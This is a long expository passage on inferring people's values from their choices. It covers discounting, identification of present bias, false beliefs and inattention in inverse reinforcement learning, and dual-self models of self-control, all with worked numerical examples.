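Under the rival rewards, a naive person at home values joining at 19 − 56/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −56 + 30/2 = −41 and leaving is worth −40. With α = 1, the person joins 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27% of the time under either set of rewards, so no number of observations would distinguish the two. But an analyst who ignores the discounting because it is a bias would conclude that the person should join and exercise under the original rewards and stay home under the rival ones. Without discounting, the rival rewards for joining and exercising total 19 − 56 + 30 = −7, and joining and then leaving is even worse, at −21.

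The rival reward function subtracts 40 from the reward for everything the person can do at the gym and adds 20 to the reward for joining. From home, the 40 points are one step away and count for only 20, so the two changes cancel. Without discounting, the 40 points count in full, and the rival makes joining 20 points worse. Subtracting any other number at the gym and adding half that number to the reward for joining would also leave the behavior unchanged. The behavior therefore puts no limit on the undiscounted value of joining, which can be made arbitrarily low with a large positive number or arbitrarily high with a large negative one. A sophisticated person's behavior doesn't distinguish the original pair of reward functions either, because that person values joining at −1 under both.

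Theorem 9 generalizes this to almost any episodic environment, requiring only that the person's actions can make some state more or less likely. It holds whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute. If the discount curve that produced the behavior gives the next step a different weight than the curve the analyst wants to use, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behavior under the first curve but different behavior under the second. When the analyst's curve is exponential, the two reward functions can even have different optimal policies.

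The condition on the next step matters because an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 also gives the next step half weight, so the 40 points cancel for that person too. Theorem 8 covers cases like this, where two curves agree at first and differ later. Unless the curves agree at every delay that could arise with the given number of states, in some episodic environment the rewards are too ambiguous to carry over from one curve to the other. This result is weaker because the environment may have to be a special one.

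The problem arises from judging rewards with different weights from the ones the person used. It can occur without time inconsistency. The exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 makes the same choices under both columns of the table, yet the undiscounted values still disagree. For many purposes an analyst can keep the person's weights, but not if the analyst regards the discounting as a bias, because correcting the bias means changing the weights.

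The rival rewards may seem bizarre, since they describe someone who loves buying memberships and hates being at the gym so much that even walking out carries a penalty of 40. Most analysts would reasonably give such a person a low prior probability, but they would then be rejecting the rival because of the prior, not because of the behavior. Something similar holds for Alice and Beth's walks to the restaurant. Evans and colleagues attached utilities to meals and a constant penalty to each step, so a reward function that penalized everything at one street corner was never a candidate.

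Changing the environment can also help tell the two sets of rewards apart. Suppose new members have to wait one step before they can use the gym, and waiting is worth 0. A naive person with the original rewards values joining at −1 − 16/3 + 30/4 ≈ 1.2 and joins 76% of the time. With the rival rewards, joining is worth 19 − 56/3 + 30/4 ≈ 7.8, and they almost always join. The 40-point penalty is now two steps away and counts for only about 13, so it no longer cancels the 20 points added to joining.

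### When the discounting is unknown too

Economists usually rule out such alternative rewards by fixing the reward of one action in each state. If staying home and leaving the gym are both worth 0 and the benefits of exercise are worth 30, only the original rewards fit a naive person with this discount curve. But the analyst rarely knows the discount curve.

Most of the economic work uses *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, the simplified curve that Laibson popularized. A reward available now has weight 1, and a reward t periods away has weight βδ^t. Here δ is ordinary discounting, and β, which is at most 1, is a one-time reduction for anything that isn't immediate. A β below 1 represents *present bias*. The question is whether choices can reveal β and δ along with the rewards.

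Without further assumptions, choices can't show whether a person is time-inconsistent. Suppose the gym-goer doesn't discount at all, and values having a membership at 1 and exercise itself at −31. At the gym, exercising is worth −31 + 30 = −1. At home, joining is worth 1, because this person doesn't plan to exercise. Both options are worth the same to the naive person, and the anchors are in place, yet this person has no bias and no regrets.

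Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove the general version for sophisticated people. Whatever β and δ the analyst assumes, exactly one set of utilities explains all the choices. The proof starts in the last period, when nothing lies ahead and the log odds of choosing an action over the anchor equal the difference in their utilities. One period earlier, the log odds are

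log odds of action k in state x = u(k, x) + βδ × (extra future value from choosing k in x)

The analyst already has the utilities for the last period and can work out the future value, so u(k, x) is the remainder. Repeating this back to the first period gives all the utilities. Each step has a free utility that can absorb the effect of a wrong β.

An *exclusion restriction* removes some of that freedom by assuming that some circumstance changes what a person can expect later without changing how much they would enjoy a given action now. If u(k, x) is the same in two states, subtracting one state's log odds from the other's cancels it, and any remaining difference must come from what the person expects later.

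Abbring and colleagues use margarine as an example. The enjoyment a household gets from one brand presumably doesn't depend on another brand's price. But buying a brand tends to make people loyal to it, and today's prices help predict tomorrow's. A household that looks ahead has a reason not to get attached to one brand when a rival brand looks likely to stay cheap. Its response to the rival's price therefore shows how much it cares about later shopping trips. (A household already loyal to the brand tells the analyst nothing this way, since buying it again changes nothing about the future.)

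A three-period example shows most easily how this separates β from δ. In the second period, only the last period lies ahead, and the analyst can calculate its value from last-period choices without knowing β or δ. If a difference of 0.5 in that value shifts the log odds by 0.3, then βδ is 0.6. More data from the second period would only measure the same product again. First-period choices add new information because the person then also cares about how the second period trades off against the third. In the first period, the person weights the third period relative to the second by δ, but knows that their later self will use βδ.

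This argument holds only if the person is sophisticated, meaning that they correctly predict their own later choices. The value of the future depends on what people expect themselves to do. The analyst can infer those expectations from what people later do only if the expectations are correct, and a naive person's are not. Abbring and colleagues note that their approach doesn't readily extend to people who are even partly naive.

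Even for sophisticated people, two exclusion restrictions may leave several possible pairs of β and δ. In a problem with an end date, the maximum number of pairs is the number of periods left after one restriction applies times the number left after the other. In a stationary problem with no end date and J states, the maximum is J², or 14,400 for the 120 states in the margarine application. That application has about 3,400 usable pairs of states, each of which can further narrow the set of possible β and δ pairs.

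The bigger practical worry is estimating β and δ precisely. Someone with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 gives the next period a weight of 0.6, as does someone with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.8. Their choices differ only because they weigh later periods differently. For two periods ahead, the weights are 0.6 and 0.48. In simulations by Abbring and colleagues, the product βδ was easy to estimate precisely, but the separate factors were not. No estimate of present bias from the margarine data is public, because the data owner had not cleared the results for release. An earlier analysis that assumed exponential discounting put the weekly discount factor at 0.41. At that rate, households would give something four weeks away less than 3% of its value, which is hard to believe as a general description of how they treat the future.

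The exclusion restrictions and the assumption that tastes are stable may also be wrong. In Richard Thaler's example, people take one apple today over two tomorrow, but would wait the extra day for two apples if both dates were a year later. A time-consistent person could make the same choices if they were hungrier today.

### Partly naive people and bed nets

Hanming Fang and Yang Wang had tried to go further in 2015. Their model of decisions about mammograms allowed people to be partly naive, so it had a third parameter for the present bias that people expect their future selves to have. They claimed that, given enough exclusion restrictions, almost every data set the model could generate would identify all the parameters.

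Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that this claim has no content. Fang and Wang's system has more equations than unknowns, so the model can produce only a vanishingly small share of all conceivable data sets, much as a line takes up none of the area of a plane. "Almost every" data set, in the sense their proof uses, excludes collections that small, and so excludes every data set the model could have generated. For example, three measurements that must each equal a₁ + a₂ pass Fang and Wang's test, but they determine only the sum, not a₁ or a₂. The comment leaves open whether the parameters of Fang and Wang's model are in fact identified. Abbring and colleagues think their later results show that a related model of welfare benefits is identified, and possibly Fang and Wang's as well.

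A study of bed nets made more progress with a population that mixes time-consistent, sophisticated and naive people. Households in rural Odisha, in eastern India, where malaria is endemic, decided whether to buy insecticide-treated nets and later whether to have them re-treated, according to NCID, a research center that hosted a seminar on the study. These two decisions suit the problem because re-treatment is a future chore when a family buys the net and an immediate one when the insecticide has worn off.

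*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2020) gives conditions under which such data identify the share of each type and the preferences of the consistent and sophisticated people. For naive and partly sophisticated people, the data only narrow the preferences to a set of possibilities. About two thirds of the sample were time-inconsistent, and both the sophisticated and the naive were considerably present-biased. Mahajan and colleagues also estimate that the underinvestment in nets caused by present bias cost about four times the price of a net. This estimate depends on a judgment about welfare, because it treats the choices people would have made without present bias as better.

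An analyst who can assume more about the shape of people's values can infer more from their choices. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, study an investor who continually decides how much to spend and how much to hold in stocks. They give conditions under which the investor's optimal plan identifies both the utilities and a discount curve of almost any shape. This is possible partly because the same utility function for spending applies at every date, which is a strong exclusion restriction. It also helps that the discount weights attach to calendar dates and don't restart each day, so the investor is in effect resolute. Their method for estimating preferences from data is narrower than the theory because it assumes exponential discounting.

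### Deadlines and commitments

Many people do their taxes just before they are due, but *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that this timing alone is not enough to conclude that they are procrastinating. In its model, a person decides each period whether to complete a task. The net benefit of completing it varies randomly, with the same distribution each period, and the analyst sees only when the task gets done.

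In this model, even a perfectly patient person with no bias becomes more likely to do the task as the deadline approaches, if they haven't done it already. Suppose the person has three days, and the net benefit of doing the task each day is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. On the last day they do it if the benefit is above zero, which happens half the time. Having that last day available is therefore worth 0.25 on average, so on the second day they act only if the benefit is above 0.25, which happens 38% of the time. On the first day the threshold is 0.39, and they act 30% of the time.

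A sophisticated person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can produce the same three numbers if the task is worth 1 on about 30% of days, 0.2 on 7%, 0.1 on 12.5%, and less than 0 on the other half. This person is less willing to wait for a better day, because they count the value of waiting at only half, but better days are also distributed differently. Heidhues and Strack prove that for any β and δ, and any completion rates that never fall as the deadline approaches, some distribution of benefits explains the data, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. In the tutorial by Evans and colleagues, the procrastinator's last-minute work was so informative because the analyst already knew the cost of the work and how the reward shrank with each day of delay.

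Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for people's willingness to restrict their own future options. Someone who locks up savings to keep a later self from spending them gives up flexibility for no immediate benefit, which is hard to explain unless they expect their preferences to reverse. Economists have long taken demand for such commitments as evidence of sophisticated present bias, but Abbring and colleagues knew of no work that had formally used this demand to identify a dynamic choice model.

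Suppose the gym offers a contract that forces new members to exercise, and that there is no softmax noise. The sophisticated person would otherwise stay home, for a value of 0. Joining with the contract is worth 1, so they would pay up to 1 for it. The naive person expects to exercise anyway, so they would pay nothing for the contract but would sign it for a small bonus. The unbiased person who just likes having a membership would lose 1 by signing, so a small bonus wouldn't be enough. An analyst who offered the contract both for a small fee and with a small bonus could tell apart people whose ordinary choices look alike, including the naive gym-goer and the unbiased one.

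However, the contract would not distinguish between the two columns of the table. Under the rival rewards, a sophisticated person who signs also values joining at 19 − 56/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they would pay the same amount. We can learn from the offer that this person discounts the future in a way they would like to overcome, but not whether exercise would be good for them once the discounting is set aside.

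## False beliefs, inattention and learning

Beth's walk past the closed noodle shop was evidence that she likes noodles, but only if she thought the shop was open. Inattention and incomplete learning can similarly mislead an analyst about someone's values.

### How belief and desire trade off

Suppose a walker believes that a noodle shop is open with probability p, and noodles are worth u to them if it is. A nearby cafe certainly offers a meal worth 4. With softmax choice and α = 1, the log odds of heading for the noodles are pu − 4. A walker with u = 6 who is 90% sure the shop is open goes there 80% of the time. So does a walker with u = 10.8 who is 50% sure, because pu is 5.4 for both. Observing the same choice repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of pu but cannot separate p from u.

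We can tell the walkers apart by changing what they believe. If both learn that the shop is open, the first goes 88% of the time and the second almost always goes.

Cognitive scientists call the joint inference of beliefs and desires Bayesian theory of mind. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes it as a product of probabilities for a goal g, beliefs b, states s and actions a:

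P(g, b | a) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀|s₀) × Π P(aₜ|bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ|sₜ)

The sum runs over possible histories of the world and the product over time steps. Each action depends on the person's belief and goal, and the true state affects actions only through belief, P(b|s). If the observer assumes that the person knows the true state, belief drops out of the formula, and actions become evidence about the world. An observer who sees a local walk confidently toward the noodle shop then has reason to think it is open.

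Beliefs about how the world responds to one's actions add many more unknowns. For a problem with n states and k actions, Rawat and Rust count one discount factor, n(k − 1) rewards and n²k beliefs about how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. The count of rewards leaves out one action per state, whose reward the analyst fixes. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) numbers. With ten states and three actions, that makes 321 unknowns and 20 numbers to find them with. (The probabilities for each action must add up to one, which settles 30 of the beliefs but hardly narrows the gap.)

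### Assuming the beliefs or assuming the rewards

Economists usually remove the beliefs from this list by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those probabilities from records of what happened. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that IRL methods make it implicitly when they learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating the probabilities.

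A lottery ticket costs 2 and gives a 1% chance of winning 100. A buyer who thinks the chance is 3% expects a gain of 1 and, with α = 1, buys on 73% of occasions. An analyst who wrongly assumes rational expectations calculates an expected loss of 1, and so can explain the purchases only by supposing that the buyer values the enjoyment of playing at 2. This analyst predicts that publishing the odds will change nothing, when in fact it would reduce purchases to 27% of occasions.

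The analyst can also assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Professional tennis suits this approach because it seems safe to say that servers want to win. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, the state is the score, and the action is the direction of the serve. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied serves to the receiver's left, right and body. If servers mixed these directions optimally, every serve strategy would give the same probability of winning the game. The data contradict this, and most elite servers could win significantly more often with a strategy that the researchers calculated. Rawat and Rust report that the researchers attribute this to distorted beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning. Inferring those beliefs also required assumptions about their mathematical form.

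The opposite mistake is also possible here. A server who enjoys hitting aces or winning long rallies might choose the same serves with accurate beliefs, and an analyst who has fixed the reward at 1 for a win would record that taste as an error.

Asking players what they believe may not reveal the beliefs they act on. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight college players to mark the best spots to aim at, then recorded where 567 serves landed. Aiming near the lines makes a serve harder to return but risks a fault, so the best spot depends on the player's accuracy. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, first or second serve, and target region, the stated target was closer to the lines than the center of the player's actual serves. The actual centers were also much nearer than the stated targets to the spots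 the researchers calculated to be best. The players may have aimed at their marks and missed in a consistent direction, or they may have acted on better judgment than they could express. If the second explanation is right, an analyst who took the stated targets as the players' beliefs would have to explain the safer serves by a dislike of risk that the players don't have.

### Mistaken ideas about how a device responds

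People often misjudge the machines they operate, and their actions can make sense given the misjudgment. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a way to infer the misjudgment from their actions. The method assumes that the person is a softmax planner whose internal model of what each action does, T(s′|s,a), may be wrong but doesn't change over time.

The method starts from a record of the person's states and actions on several training tasks whose rewards are known. An ordinary learning algorithm would fit T to what happened after each action, but that would recover the real behavior of the machine. The person expected something else, and the evidence for what they expected lies in the actions they chose. So the method looks for one T, shared by all the tasks, and a separate set of action values Qᵢ for each task i. These have to satisfy two demands. The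 Qᵢ should make the recorded actions probable under the softmax rule, and they should be the values that a planner with beliefs T and rewards Rᵢ would calculate. The amount by which they miss the second demand is

δᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − Σ T(s′|s,a) [Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

The algorithm adjusts T and the Qᵢ together to minimize the negative log probability of the recorded actions plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared δᵢ. It outputs an estimate of T.

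One training task is not enough to infer T, the person's beliefs about what their actions do, because if they always head for the same target, a T in which every action leads straight to it can explain anything they do. Using several targets rules this out, because the same beliefs must then explain different actions. It also helps to assume that the person only expects results that some available action could really produce, as when they have mixed up the buttons.

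Reddy and colleagues first tested this on simulated people, whose beliefs they knew. In a grid of 49 squares, one simulated user had the four direction buttons scrambled so that, for example, pressing "left" moved them down. The method recovered the user's beliefs more accurately with more training tasks. It did much better when the confusion was the same everywhere than when it varied from square to square. Another simulated user steered an object as if inertia did not exist, and kept overshooting the target. From these failures, the method correctly inferred that the user believed there was no inertia.

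The grid also shows how an analyst can mistake a false belief for a preference. A user who wants to go left keeps pressing "left" but moves down each time. Standard IRL assumes that the user knows what the button does, so it treats the downward moves as intended and learns the wrong rewards. When Reddy and colleagues gave the same IRL algorithm the recovered beliefs, it learned accurate rewards. A method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than first learning the beliefs on tasks with known rewards.

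Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task, and each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and looked for a mixture of them under which the unassisted play would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered most, and the best-fitting speed was lower than the real one. To help a player, the program calculated where the player's button press would have taken the craft in the slower game and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game.

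With help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a significant change. So the players seem to have noticed that the actions they entered differed from the ones they intended.

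The study is weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slower. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would also help someone who understood the physics perfectly but could not react in time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know how a system works but lack the mental resources to plan with that knowledge. The program had trained each player's assistance on earlier players' rounds, and models fitted afterward to each player's own rounds came out the same. Either a shared misconception or the ordinary limits of human reflexes would produce that pattern. Reddy and colleagues also did not infer the players' values, because the goal of the game was already known. The evidence that correcting for beliefs improves the inferred rewards comes only from simulated users.

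### Planning with part of the scene

A driver may know exactly what ice does and still fail to take a patch of it into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model such a driver as someone who picks out a subset C of the objects in view, plans perfectly as if nothing else were there, and then drives in the full scene. The driver tends to pick subsets that lead to good results and contain few objects:

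P(C|s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C))

V(s, π_C) is how well the resulting plan actually works, |C| is the number of objects the driver keeps in mind, and H is a bias toward or away from certain kinds of object. H adds a weight λ for each such object in C.

Suppose that noticing a patch of ice would improve the driver's expected result by 8 points, and keeping it in mind takes away 1 point. An unbiased driver then gains 7 points and notices the patch 99.9% of the time. A driver with a weight of −10 for ice ends up at −3 and notices it only about 5% of the time. If noticing the patch were worth 20 points instead of 8, this biased driver would almost always notice it. A habit of ignoring ice therefore shows when ice matters moderately and disappears when it matters a lot.

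To infer the weights, the analyst considers every subset the driver might have had in mind, calculates the probability of the observed route under each, and averages these probabilities using P(C|s). The best estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed routes most probable. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights for ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and gave the analyst 125 trips by each driver. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the truth, but those for parked cars were less accurate. Hitting a parked car lost the driver 100 points and ended the trip, so drivers usually noticed parked cars whatever their bias, and their routes gave little evidence of that bias.

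The researchers also tried to explain 100 trips by a driver with a weight of −10 for ice using standard IRL. They gave the IRL model the real rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, or on ice between cones, and adjust the amount of noise and the discount factor. It still fit poorly. The real driver crossed two icy spots about equally often, but the best IRL model crossed mainly the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. An analyst who accepted that model would mistake an oversight for a liking for ice. The analyst could at least tell from the poor fit that something was wrong, but the researchers had looked for a scene in which standard IRL would fail, and the problem might not be visible in other scenes.

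A larger test used ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers, using 80 trips (about 12 minutes of driving) per driver. In all these tests, the analyst knew the rewards and the list of possible biases, and each driver kept the same objects in mind for a whole trip. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human behavior.

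If the rewards are unknown too, inattention and indifference can look the same. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone guiding a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. In the paper's model, the probability of a movement τ is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behavior, just as only pu did for the noodle shop. If the robot mistakes inattention for indifference, it will carry coffee too close to laptops.

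Their solution is to change what the person pays attention to. The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop still varies once the person is thinking about it, they probably don't care about that distance.

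In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation raised a normalized score for the learned rewards by 0.021. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explaining, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The experimenters had told the participants to care about all four features, and the explanation always named the right one. The study therefore shows that people can act on such an explanation, but not that the robot can tell inattention from indifference.

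People can reasonably choose not to find something out. In models of *rational inattention*, they decide how much information to gather, given that gathering it is costly. Rawat and Rust describe a method that tests whether choices fit such a model and, if they do, recovers both the rewards and the cost of information. They also cite a proof by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay that, for a single choice, the best way to gather costly information leads to softmax probabilities. Softmax choice can therefore describe someone who made no mistake, given how much information was worth gathering.

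### Watching someone who is still learning

The methods so far treat a false belief as fixed, but people can correct their beliefs. A new viewer on a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an analyst can infer while the viewer is still learning. The analyst sees which films the viewer chose but not how rewarding each one was, which only the viewer observes.

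The answer depends on what the analyst can assume about the learning. A weak assumption is that the viewer has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the average reward lost per night by not always picking the best genre shrinks to zero. The analyst can then do nearly as well as the viewer by guessing each night that the best genre is the one the viewer picked the night before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these guesses lose at most 1 more in total than the viewer's choices.

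However, assuming that the viewer has no regret does not reveal how much they like the genres they don't watch. Suppose the viewer watches a thriller every night. Thrillers might be worth 1 to them and everything else 0, or all genres might be worth the same. The viewer has no regret in either case. Each night, the analyst's guess must be wrong by at least half the distance between these two possibilities in at least one of the cases, so the total error can grow in proportion to the number of nights. If the service stops offering thrillers, the analyst does not know what to recommend instead.

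Abdel Sadek and colleagues get further by assuming that the viewer makes softmax choices based on current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The analyst counts how often the viewer has chosen each genre and estimates the difference in value between two genres as (1/α) log(N₁/N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are their counts.

For example, suppose a viewer with α = 1 values thrillers 1.39 more than comedies, which leads to choosing them 80% of the time. For the first 20 nights, the viewer doesn't know this and chooses each genre equally often. An analyst who assumes those choices reflect a settled preference concludes that the viewer likes both genres equally. The early choices bias the estimate less as later ones accumulate. After 200 nights, the expected counts are 154 thrillers and 46 comedies, which give an estimated difference of 1.21. After 2,000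 nights, the estimate is 1.37.

The general result is that the average error shrinks toward zero in this way, roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T nights if the viewer learns at a similar rate. The result requires the analyst to know α and applies only once the viewer has tried every option. The guarantee is weaker if the viewer rarely chooses some options, because the logarithm of a small count is very sensitive to chance. A similar guarantee for predicting the viewer's eventual choice probabilities is still a conjecture.

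When choices have later consequences, the result lets us infer only the Q-values, and only up to a constant in each state. Potential shaping leaves the rewards as ambiguous as they would be if the person had nothing left to learn.

The results also do not apply to people who never learn how much they would like an option, such as the short-sighted person who always picks chocolate over the untried option. An analyst who assumes that this person's estimates of how much they would like each option become accurate over time will wrongly infer that they prefer chocolate, when they have not been curious enough to try the alternative.

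### Beliefs that excuse the act

Each of these methods assumes that a person's beliefs are separate from their desires. Reddy and colleagues' method requires the person to have the same beliefs across tasks with different rewards, and Evans and colleagues give beliefs and utilities independent priors. But some people believe something partly because it permits what they want to do.

A smoker might value the pleasure of smoking at 3 and the illness it may cause at −10. If the true risk of illness is 50%, smoking has an expected value of −2 for him, but he believes the risk is 20%, which gives an expected value of 1, so he smokes. If he got the 20% figure from a misleading advertisement, this is an ordinary false belief. An analyst who knows what he believes can recover his values, correct the risk and conclude that, by his own standards, he would be better off quitting. An analyst who assumes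 the smoker knows the true risk will underestimate how much he cares about his health.

But he may have settled on 20% because it lets him smoke in peace. Then his belief depends on the rewards. If he didn't enjoy smoking, he would have had no use for a comforting figure and might have accepted the true one. Telling him the facts worked in the noodle shop example but may not work here, because he can find another excuse. If asked what he believes, he will sincerely answer 20%.

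*Motivated Beliefs in Coordination Games* (Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi, 2022) models wishful thinking by replacing rational expectations with "optimal" subjective beliefs. People in the model generally react too much or too little to public information, depending on what affects their payoffs. Even people who start out identical can come to disagree about what the same information means.

If the smoker readily accepts evidence that asbestos is dangerous but resists equally good evidence about cigarettes, his wish to smoke is probably shaping what he believes. The analyst could then infer that he both wants to smoke and fears illness, since he would need no excuse if he lacked either motive. But the analyst still wouldn't know whether to correct the belief, because the man's smoking can be explained equally well if the belief is a mistake or if he has chosen it for his own comfort. An analyst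 who takes the first view will advise him to quit, while one who takes the second may leave him alone.

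## Self-control as a conflict between two systems

Hyperbolic discounting explains the smoker's lapse as a change of preference between morning and evening. Rival models give him two reward functions at once, one impulsive and one reflective, and penalize overriding the impulse. When he lights up, his reflective reward function still ranks abstaining higher, which is closer to the conflict Davidson described. The analyst has to infer both reward functions from the same behavior, then decide which, if either, to treat as the person's values.

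### From cashews to menus

In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, Richard Thaler traces the idea to a dinner party. His guests, fellow economics students, were eating their way through a large bowl of cashews before the meal. He took the bowl away and they thanked him, although in economic theory an extra option can't hurt, because one can always turn it down. Thaler and Hersh Shefrin explained the thanks by dividing a person into a *doer*, who cares only about current pleasure, and a *planner*, who tries to maximize the sum of the doer's pleasures over time. The planner can put the nuts out of reach or make the doer feel guilty, but guilt makes every nut less enjoyable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) contrasts this model, in which the planner and the doer exist at the same time, with Robert Strotz's earlier one, in which a present self conflicts with future selves.

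Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, gave the cost of resisting a precise form. In their example, a woman chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. Let u(x) be how much she values meal x when nothing else is on the menu, and v(x) how tempting it is. She values a menu A at

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), where x and y range over the meals in A

She orders the meal with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting meal and the one she orders. Suppose u is 4 for a vegetarian dish and 1 for a hamburger, while v is 0 for the dish and 2 for the hamburger. At lunch she orders the vegetarian dish, because its total is 4 and the hamburger's is 3. A menu with only that dish is worth 4 to her, but a menu with both is worth 4 − 2 = 2. She would therefore give up as much as 2 to get the hamburger off the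 menu, even though she wouldn't order it. Beth, who took the long way to the cafe, would give up nothing to remove a temptation she knew she would resist.

Her lunch orders reveal only the sum u + v. Her choice of restaurant provides the missing information, much as demand for commitments does in discounting models. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that preferences over menus take this form exactly when they satisfy four conditions, and that these preferences then identify the two rankings. The distinctive condition is that if she prefers menu A to menu B, she ranks the two menus combined no higher than A and no lower than B. This condition excludes people who find many small temptations harder to resist than one large one.

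### The price of resisting

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) describe a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which acts in a single period. All the selves have the same preferences about the present, but the short-run selves ignore the future. The long-run self can change what the current short-run self wants, but doing so reduces utility in that period. This explains why someone might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but wait for the $110 when both dates are a month away. The current short-run self is indifferent to a choice about next month, so the long-run self can choose the $110 with almost no loss of utility.

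The cost of self-control may also rise faster than the temptation does. As evidence, Fudenberg and Levine cite experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist when they had other things on their minds. *Uphill self-control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2010) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to allow for costs that rise this way.

When the cost of control grows more than proportionally with the temptation forgone, an option the person doesn't take can change which of the others they choose. Suppose a diner's reflective values are 4 for fruit, 2 for a cookie and −3 for cake, the corresponding temptation values are 0, 1 and 3, and the cost of control is the square of the temptation forgone. If only fruit and the cookie are available, fruit is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and the cookie 2, so the diner takes fruit. If cake is also available, fruit is worth 4 − 9 = −5, the cookie 2 − 4 = −2 and the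 cake −3, so the diner takes the cookie. An analyst who didn't know about the cake would conclude that this person prefers cookies to fruit.

A short-run self that ignores the future also makes the model too sensitive to timing. If a period lasts a day, cake tonight is fully tempting but cake tomorrow morning isn't tempting at all. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self‐Control*, show that this problem disappears if the short-run self cares somewhat about the future. They also let the difficulty of self-control depend on how much of it the person has used recently. So someone who resists temptation at lunch and gives in at night may have had the same values all day.

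### Donuts and kale

Alexander Peysakhovich extends these models to sequences of choices in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. A person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1's rewards, r₁, are 1 for the donut and 0 for kale. System 2's rewards, r₂, are −1 for the donut and 1 for kale. The person picks the action a with the highest value of

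r₂(a) − ψ[r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

Here a* is system 1's best action, and ψ is the penalty for overriding each unit of system 1's reward. Eating the donut requires no control and is worth −1. Kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the person chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2.

The person might instead choose today what to eat tomorrow. Both systems discount exponentially, but system 1 discounts more steeply, with a factor of γ₁ = 0.6 compared with γ₂ = 0.99 for system 2. The donut is then worth −γ₂ and kale is worth γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the person chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁, or 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 therefore chooses kale for tomorrow, but would choose the donut if they were eating right away.

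| Snack eaten | Value of donut | Value of kale | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | Donut |
| Tomorrow | −0.99 | 0.99 − 1.8 = −0.81 | Kale |

This person eats a donut today and, given the chance, commits to kale for tomorrow. The preference reverses even though neither system discounts hyperbolically. If the two discount factors were equal, both limits would be 2 and the preference would not reverse.

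In a longer sequence of choices, the cost of control today depends on what system 1 is giving up, and so on what it predicts the person will do later. Peysakhovich calls system 1 *naive* if it predicts that the person will follow every later impulse, and *sophisticated* if it predicts what they will really do. With a naive system 1, the person acts like a rational planner with discount factor γ₂ and the reward function

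r(s,a) = r₂(s,a) − ψ[V₁(s) − Q₁(s,a)]

V₁ and Q₁ are the values that system 1 would calculate if it were in full control. If system 1 is sophisticated, the person chooses the policy that maximizes V₂ + ψV₁, where each V is the sum of one system's rewards, discounted at that system's own rate.

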